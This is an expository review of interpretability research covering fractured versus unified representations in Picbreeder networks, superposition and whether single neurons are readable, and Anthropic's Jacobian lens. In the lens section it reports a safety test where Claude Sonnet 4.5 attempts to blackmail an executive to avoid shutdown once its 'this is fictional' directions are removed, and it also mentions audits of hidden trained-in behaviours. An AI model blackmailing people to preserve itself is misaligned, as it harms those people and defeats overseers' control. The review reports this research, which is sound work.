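The comparison covers three of the thousands of pictures on Picbreeder. The evidence about evolved networks is broader, because Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune that found similar organisation to be common on the site. But the two sets of networks differ in much more than whether the search had a target.

One difference is that people selected the Picbreeder networks. Every picture a visitor saw came from a network with random changes. A network that produced noise whenever its weights changed would probably have had few descendants, because visitors would have seen little worth choosing. Picbreeder thus indirectly selected for the property that the weight test measures, while the loss in gradient descent depended only on the colours of the pixels. People are also drawn to symmetry, as Kumar and colleagues note.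 The weight test shows that matching a picture does not by itself produce the property it measures, but it is weaker evidence that gradient descent has a special defect.

Evolution does not guarantee readable results either. Thompson's evolved circuit was unlike anything an engineer would design, though that search had a fixed target. In biology, many genes influence many traits, which looks more entangled than factored, according to the blog Emerging Scholars (2025). Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's algorithm without people and with existing Picbreeder pictures as targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests the algorithm alone did not produce the tidy networks, but the experiment both removed human choice and added a target, so it can't separate their effects.

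Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues have since rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models instead of people choosing the pictures (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). Their version could help to separate the two explanations, but they aimed to recreate the conditions of the original site, not the quality of its networks' representations.

### Getting tidier networks from gradient descent

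Two follow-up studies suggest that gradient descent can, at least in part, produce organised networks even with a fixed picture as the target. If so, the lack of a target is not essential to producing them.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the part of an evolved network that determines its wiring and retrained the remaining weights from random values. With suitable settings, some of the new neuron images were symmetrical. They also developed a way to find good wiring without an evolved network to copy. When two neurons in a layer have very similar images, their method deletes one, retrains the network and repeats. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical images.

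To score the results, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. In their networks, between 5 and 28 per cent of weights passed, depending on the picture and the optimizer. Networks that three standard methods had cut to the same size scored zero. However, a weight that does almost nothing would also pass, so the score measures how well the picture stays recognizable, not whether the changes are meaningful.

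The score also depended on depth, peaking at a different number of layers for each picture and falling quickly on either side. The experiments are more convincing than the theory Do and colleagues offer to explain them. Under that theory, nearly all solutions at the best size are well organised, but their own table of predictions puts the share at 0.26 per cent for a target with three parts.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a team that includes two of the original researchers, changed the loss instead of the wiring. They recreated the disorganised butterfly, then trained another network with a helper that tries to squeeze each neuron's image of 65,536 numbers into just two numbers and rebuild it. The main network minimises

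pixel error + 0.1 × the helper's rebuilding error

so it does better if its neurons have simple, regular images. The researchers rescale the images first, so the network cannot lower the penalty merely by making its activations smaller. The helper learns only from the quarter of each image that it already rebuilds best, which stops it from adapting to irregular patterns.

In the successful runs, the neurons' images followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely. Success depended on the random starting weights. The network also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, and many of its neurons had near-duplicate images. Symmetrical images are just one part of the original paper's idea of a unified representation, so this network only partly meets the ideal.

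Sheppard and colleagues also tested the penalty on transformers learning to divide modulo 97, a close relative of the addition task, and measured how long they took to reach 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems. These are the medians of eight runs for the fastest version, which applied the penalty to attention weights:

| Training | Steps without the penalty | Steps with the penalty | Speed-up |
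|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 98,000 | 8,000 | 12 times |
| Without weight decay | 1,255,000 | 11,000 | 114 times |

Two of the eight runs with the penalty but no weight decay never reached 99 per cent. With weight decay, the version most like the one used for the butterfly, which applied the penalty to individual neurons, only halved the number of steps. Without weight decay, it succeeded in one run of eight. In some versions, even a helper with fixed random weights made learning two to three times faster, so part of the benefit comes from compression alone. The experiment shows that pressure towards simpler internals can help a network generalise, but it did not test whether people could understand those internals.

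The experiments support a modest version of the original claim. Networks with the same output can differ greatly in how organised they are, and this depends partly on how they reached that output. The factors include the starting weights, the wiring, any penalties, and the order in which a network acquires symmetry, a face and a skull. Nobody has yet shown how much of Picbreeder's success came from having no target.

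### Whether large language models are fractured

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as a small-scale version of a large model, with each pixel standing for one possible question and answer. Their evidence that large models are fractured comes mostly from inconsistent answers. GPT-3, an early language model, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. The later GPT-4 answered correctly. The researchers say GPT-4 may have unified its ways of adding, or may still be fractured but have been trained on enough examples that the fracture doesn't show.

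That makes the hypothesis hard to test through behaviour, since correct answers fit both possibilities. Wrong answers don't settle the question either, because a single adding mechanism would also fail if it received poor inputs from the words for animals.

Kumar and colleagues cite internal evidence, including the arithmetic heuristics found by Nikankin and colleagues and the local rules in Othello-GPT. But other findings point towards shared mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses an addition feature in journal citations, and Llama-3.1-8B uses some neurons both for sums and for questions about dates and times, so arithmetic in these models is at least partly unified.

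Sheppard and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed. They count the orderly curves that language models use for character counts and days of the week as signs of good representation, but they also cite a test in which GPT-5's score for following instructions dropped by 18.3 per cent after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones of rarer topics.

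A direct test would be to train one picture network on more and more skulls and see whether it starts to represent their symmetry. Kumar and colleagues propose this test but leave it for later work. When Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures, the organised features disappeared, but those pictures were unrelated and shared less structure than skulls do.

### Disorder or alien concepts

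The network trained to draw the skull is hard to read, but the difficulty need not come from concepts that people lack, since a network with the same layout can draw the same skull in a familiar way. Sheppard and colleagues argue that researchers who cannot read a network too easily blame their tools or conclude that its representations are alien, when it may just contain a jumble of heuristics. Disorder is a third possible obstacle to reading a network, alongside its size and unfamiliar concepts.

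A fractured network can still be easy to read. Network D is fractured, yet anyone can see that it draws two eyes separately. Fractured networks become hard to read when they have many separate pieces that interfere with one another.

Disorder is also hard to diagnose without relying on human concepts. Kumar and colleagues judge a network by whether its parts match a mouth, a stem or a wing. A network that drew the skull by an efficient rule nobody had thought of might fail that test and look fractured. Symmetry is a more objective standard, because it is a property of the picture, not of how people divide it up, but most tasks have no regularity that is as easy to check. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably tell a disordered representation from a good one that uses unfamiliar concepts. The distinction matters because better training might make a disordered network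 readable, whereas people would still have to learn any new concepts in a well-organized one.

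## The dispute over whether single neurons can be read

One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020), and it became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron. If most neurons were like this, inspecting them one at a time would reveal little about how a network works, and the network would seem alien even if every concept in it were ordinary.

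In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread this evidence, and that people can understand most neurons in large language models. The argument mainly targets the superposition hypothesis, which had become the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training tiny networks to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Five features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon, with each feature's direction 72 degrees from the next.

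To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbouring corners of the pentagon and −0.809 for corners two steps apart. Activating one feature therefore changes the readings for all the others, an unwanted effect called interference.

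| Features active at strength 1 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The network can remove some of the interference by subtracting 0.309 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. When only feature 1 is active, this leaves only the reading for feature 1. It also works when features 1 and 2 are active together. But when features 1 and 3 are active, only the reading for feature 2 survives, even though feature 2 is absent. No better method of reading could fix this, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same point as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.618.

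Superposition therefore helps only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five features is independently present in 1 per cent of inputs, about 4.8 per cent of inputs contain exactly one feature and only about 0.1 per cent contain two or more. A network that stores all five will seldom be wrong, whereas one that gives each feature its own dimension can store only two. Interference also tends to be weaker in larger networks, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.03.

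The pentagon also produces polysemantic neurons. If one neuron lies along direction 1, its activation equals reading 1, so it is positive for features 1, 2 and 5. Someone who examined only that neuron would see it respond to three unrelated features.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation for it, so a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. For example, two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but the first neuron responds to both. Features that the network represents non-linearly can also make a neuron look polysemantic.

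### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

If a network does use superposition, its neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers first have to find the overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths f, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

f = max(0, E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

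Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. The number λ sets the weight of the second part. Some versions instead keep only the k strongest features. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. Lindsey and colleagues used this kind of network to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

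An autoencoder with five features could recover the pentagon if it saw mostly inputs with one feature active. It would still encode features 1 and 3, when both are active at strength 1, as feature 2 at strength 0.618. Both encodings rebuild the same vector, but the penalty is 2λ for the pair and only 0.618λ for feature 2.

On real models, the rebuilt vectors are never exact, and the errors matter. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that when one of the best autoencoders of the time replaces the activations at a single layer of a language model, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tend to report this damage as a change in loss, which makes it look small. Bushnaq explains that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss are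 the hardest to achieve.

The features can also change from one training run to another. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 had a close match in the other. In this setup, many of the rest had barely moved from their random starting directions. Such features may still help to rebuild the layer's output, but it is hard to argue that they are the concepts the model uses.

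### The argument that the evidence was misread

Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, accepts that many neurons respond to several things, but proposes as a working hypothesis that the combinations are not arbitrary. Under superposition, a network can put two unrelated features in one neuron because they seldom occur together, so an observer learns almost nothing from the combination. If the things a neuron responds to are related, people can work out what the neuron does without training a second network.

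The essay begins with a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the combination doesn't represent cars, because a pattern counts as a representation only if later computation uses it. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that appears to store a feature this way.

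Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars have in common, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Almost any two objects share some shape, so this explanation is convincing only if other V shapes activate the neuron too.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata blames problems with the architecture, which later designs fixed to help deep layers learn. After retraining the network with these fixes, at the same size and on the same data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

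Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Superposition predicts that each neuron in a smaller network will respond to more unrelated things. Instead, neurons in the small networks responded to broader categories, such as all cars, while those in the large networks responded to particular kinds. This is probably the essay's best evidence against superposition in these classifiers, although it depends on a person's judgement of which things are related.

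The retrained networks don't show that people can read the neurons of every older network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of AlexNet based on neurons are less complete and less interpretable than those based on the directions in which its activations vary most. Cammarata might not disagree, since AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1.

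Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its response from one thing to related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated patterns. No ordinary human category contains exactly these strings, but people can follow the steps that connect them, so the neuron represents familiar content in an unfamiliar form.

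But a story about relatedness is easy to construct after the fact. In the *Media Monitor* summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the post little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Watching neurons grow during training partly answers the first criticism, because it shows the order in which the responses appeared. Predicting a neuron's next offshoot before it grew would be even more convincing.

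Even if Cammarata is right about the famous examples, superposition occurs in some trained networks. Stevinson and colleagues produced it in small classifiers, and Beckmann and colleagues found it in the model trained on taxi routes. In large language models, readable neurons can also coexist with overlapping directions in the residual stream. Each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to a residual stream with 2,560 dimensions. At most 2,560 vectors can be perpendicular to one another in that space, so many of the neurons' vectors must overlap, even if each neuron clearly responds to one thing.

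Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability work and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Evidence from researchers outside Goodfire is therefore especially useful.

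### Whether people can describe what a neuron responds to

Cammarata's figures for language models count poles rather than neurons. A neuron in most current language models multiplies two numbers together. If g and u are two different weighted sums of its inputs, its activation is

a = u × g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The part that depends on g acts as a gate. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. With g = 3, the activation is 5.7 if u = 2 and −5.7 if u = −2. With g = −3, the activation is within 0.3 of zero for both values of u.

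A neuron with activation a adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector, so its positive and negative activations, called its two poles, push the stream in opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that, at high activations, the poles respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input. The poles can therefore have completely different triggers, and a researcher who treats them as one unit may mistake two simple detectors for a single polysemantic one.

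In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron in a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

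Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models, but warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor could reasonably call this one job or several. Cammarata thinks the more important question is why these things share a neuron.

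Including weak activations changes how neurons compare with transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of whether a unit's examples are distinctive enough for a judge to sort them correctly. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire argue that the strong activations are what matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), they studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. As Bushnaq warned, though, a small percentage increase in a good model's loss may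 still correspond to a substantial drop in ability.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons make each neuron fire and which later ones use its output, and grouped the resulting patterns into "modes". A neuron that seems to have two unrelated triggers may have only one mode, if the same later neurons use it in the same way each time. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

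They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted its behaviour. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though using random text makes this a fairly easy test. More impressively, passages written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description also undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

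Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". An automated description of the neuron's triggers didn't mention the name.

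Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. They read the neurons' output with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. A concept without a word would be hard to detect this way, so the result is stronger evidence against neurons that mix familiar concepts than against neurons that represent alien ones.

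Audits that depend on descriptions can also find themes that aren't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that several standard methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide some evidence that does not depend on descriptions. They looked for transcoder features whose weights closely match those of a single neuron. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, such features made up about half of the active features in late layers. They also accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' resemblance to the original layers, measured by how each responds to small changes in its input. The layer where only about 22,000 of a million features recurred has 20,480 poles, and almost half of the recurring features matched one.

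These results link neurons to findings that researchers first made with learned features. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight clear features for position in a line of text, similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each followed a single neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, addition in the transcoders depended mostly on the features that matched Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons. Removing those features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

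Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that single neurons capture some things poorly. When they searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the best neuron in close to none. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, but none was specific to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did isolate the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure whether these combinations function as units in the model, but the example suggests that some concepts are represented by groups of neurons.

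### Whether people understand the circuits

*Media Monitor* also reports criticism from Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center. Hilton puts the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 per cent, and thinks Cammarata's post misleads the public about how far the field has come. That figure depends on how one measures understanding, but it can be true even if 90 per cent of poles have one main job, because someone can know each neuron's job without knowing how the neurons work together.

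*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from neurons can be as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. But researchers had chosen that task in advance, so the result doesn't show how much of what a model ordinarily does is equally simple.

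In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Goodfire, looked for circuits without first choosing tasks. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million pieces of text, estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that often appeared together. They then tested each group on new text. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction and keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost unchanged.

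One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The model's first choice to continue "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", with a probability of 75 per cent. Without the six neurons, its first choice is "crucial". The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, but on most such prompts the researchers could keep only these six, plus four others that are active almost everywhere, without changing the prediction much.

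The six neurons partly duplicate one another. The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. Starting with only the group and the four general neurons, they removed different members of the group:

| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
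| Only the strongest one | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

In some groups of neurons, a researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Removing a single neuron has a larger effect in other groups. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The method found thousands of groups of neurons, but they explain only a small part of what the model does. For 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for random groups. For 3.3 per cent of prompts, a group could account for the contributions of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. Much of what the groups do is fairly simple. A language model classified 42.3 per cent of a large sample as completing common phrases, and only 3.7 per cent as retrieving information or calculating.

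Shilov and colleagues allow that the true figure could be higher than 10.3 per cent. They examined neurons only at the last token of each prompt, so they would have missed any circuit that gathers information at earlier tokens. Their method also assigned each neuron to just one group at a time. The low figure could reflect the method, or it could mean that most predictions depend on many neurons at once.

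*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open models, favours the second possibility. It measured how many neurons each model has to keep for each token so that its loss rises by no more than the 2.9 per cent that Tigges and colleagues reported. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises steeply.

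| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Inneratom-ai also questions whether the model that Tigges and colleagues chose is as sparse as it looks. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. When all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router sends similar tokens to the same expert. Inneratom-ai has not yet tested this in the Goodfire model, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect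 there.

The study counts how many neurons the model needs and doesn't test whether people can describe them, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent figure, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. A person may be unable to check a prediction that depends on 286,000 neurons, even if it involves no alien concepts.

Facts also seem to be spread across many neurons, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter a large number of them before a model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented things connected with the fact, so a person can recognise the parts of the computation, but that doesn't explain why those parts together produce one answer instead of another.

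### Whether people can predict behaviour

People often want to understand circuits so they can predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. The blogger testingthewaters argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that the Goodfire results depend heavily on the texts the researchers used. Neurons that look simple on ordinary prose might behave differently on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safety training, or on a pattern the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Testingthewaters also suggests, as a basic standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

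The evidence from Shilov and colleagues doesn't answer this objection, because their test prompts, though new, came from the same mix of educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text as the prompts they had used to find the groups. The descriptions in Tigges and colleagues' study predict when a neuron fires, not what the model will do. We can learn from a good description of the "John" neuron that the model is more likely to output "John" when the neuron fires, but not whether other neurons will outweigh it.

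Shone and Dunlap tested practical uses of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons' output vectors to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

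Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. This is closer to what testingthewaters asks for, because the auditor was looking for behaviour that ordinary use might not reveal. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how they hid it.

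These results are useful, but none of them requires a complete account of the model. *Media Monitor* reports that Neel Nanda finds Cammarata's work interesting but doesn't think it greatly changes the overall outlook for interpretability. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

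## How much of a language model's internal activity can be put into words

In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two methods that turn a whole activation vector into words without anyone having to work out a description from examples. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder produces a few short paragraphs. At first sight, their results suggest very different answers about how much of a model's activity can be put into words.

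### The Jacobian lens

A language model turns its final residual-stream vector into words by multiplying it by a table of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same table to vectors from earlier layers. This works less well the earlier the layer, because the layers after it change what each direction represents.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, corrects for those changes. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each coordinate of a final vector would change if someone slightly changed each coordinate of an earlier one. If h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and token t, the lens uses

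J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

taken over a thousand prompts, over every token t, and over t′ = t and every later token. It then scores the whole vocabulary:

scores = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are the ones the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context.

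Suppose that vectors have only two coordinates, which in the final layer are the scores for "eight" and "spider", in that order. Suppose also that the layers between a middle layer and the final one swap the coordinates on average. The Jacobian lens then converts a middle-layer vector of (3, 1) to (1, 3) and ranks "spider" first. The logit lens reads (3, 1) directly and ranks "eight" first.

Averaging over many prompts separates a concept from its use in any one of them. Strengthening the model's representation of a spider makes "8" more likely if the question is about legs, and may make "silk" more likely if it is about webs. These prompt-specific effects shrink in the average, while the general tendency to produce "spider" remains.

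Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then the answer, 49.

### Whether the model uses the words on the list

A word could appear on the list without affecting the answer. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation vector lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

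Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", which would let the swap change the answer without involving the idea of a spider.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the word directions matter more than the rest of the vector. For each of 90 questions, they built a vector for the unstated concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split this vector into a combination of 25 word directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

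| Part of the concept's vector | Approximate share of its variance | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions | 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's word directions held fixed | 85–90% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder mostly works by changing the word directions in later layers.

Words that never reach the output can also affect how a model behaves in safety tests. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an executive. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13.

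### What a tenth of the variance means

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors one can make by adding a few word directions, usually no more than 25. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, the J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations in the layers they measured. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as less than a tenth of the model's overall internal activity.

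The one-tenth figure depends on the limit of about 25 directions, so it doesn't show that the other nine tenths cannot be put into words. The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough word directions might reproduce any vector. The researchers chose the limit because about 25 directions are typically active above chance at once. Those 25 don't correspond to 25 separate ideas. After the single word "shark", for example, the list included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

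Variance is also a poor measure of importance. Suppose one coordinate is 3 or −3 equally often, and another is 1 or −1 equally often. The second accounts for only 10 per cent of the variance, but it distinguishes two cases just as well as the first, and later layers could rely on it alone. Something similar may happen in real models. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplifies word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, so a small part of the vector can have a large effect.

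### What the model can do without the word directions

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the rest of the activity can do by itself by removing the ten most active word directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, so that the removal would disrupt the model's internal steps and not just its choice of words.

Even the heaviest version hardly affected Sonnet 4.5's scores for answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, classifying sentiment or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy fell most, to nearly zero, on questions with an unstated middle step. Scores for translation, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

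Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. The evidence in the full paper is more mixed, because the model fell below Haiku 4.5 on trivia questions, among other tasks. The model may still recognise a fact among several options when it can no longer produce it unaided.

A model can need the same information for two tasks but use word directions to carry it in only one of them. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish.

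Another experiment concerned the character counts that language models use to decide where to break a line. When the model only continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, the lens listed no numbers, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the prompt asked for the length of a line, the lens listed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The swap also changed the answer from "F" to "S" when the prompt asked for the first letter of that number.

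The activity outside the J-space therefore includes quantities that people have words for and that the model can name when prompted. Results from sparse autoencoders support this, since the features they find there mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping. So we can't treat the nine tenths of activity outside the J-space as a measure of alien content.

We also can't use the lens to rule out alien content, because it has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Even a familiar phrase such as "prompt injection" appears as two words, and a concept that nobody has named might be spread over many unrelated ones. At some positions, the top words make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether the cause is noise in the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they fail to recognise. The lens's word lists are also mostly unreadable in the first third of the network,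 either because those layers hold little that the model could put into words or because the lens cannot read them.

### Translating activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the limit of one word per direction. Their method uses two modified copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h in place of a token's starting vector and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ that should match h. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

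1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

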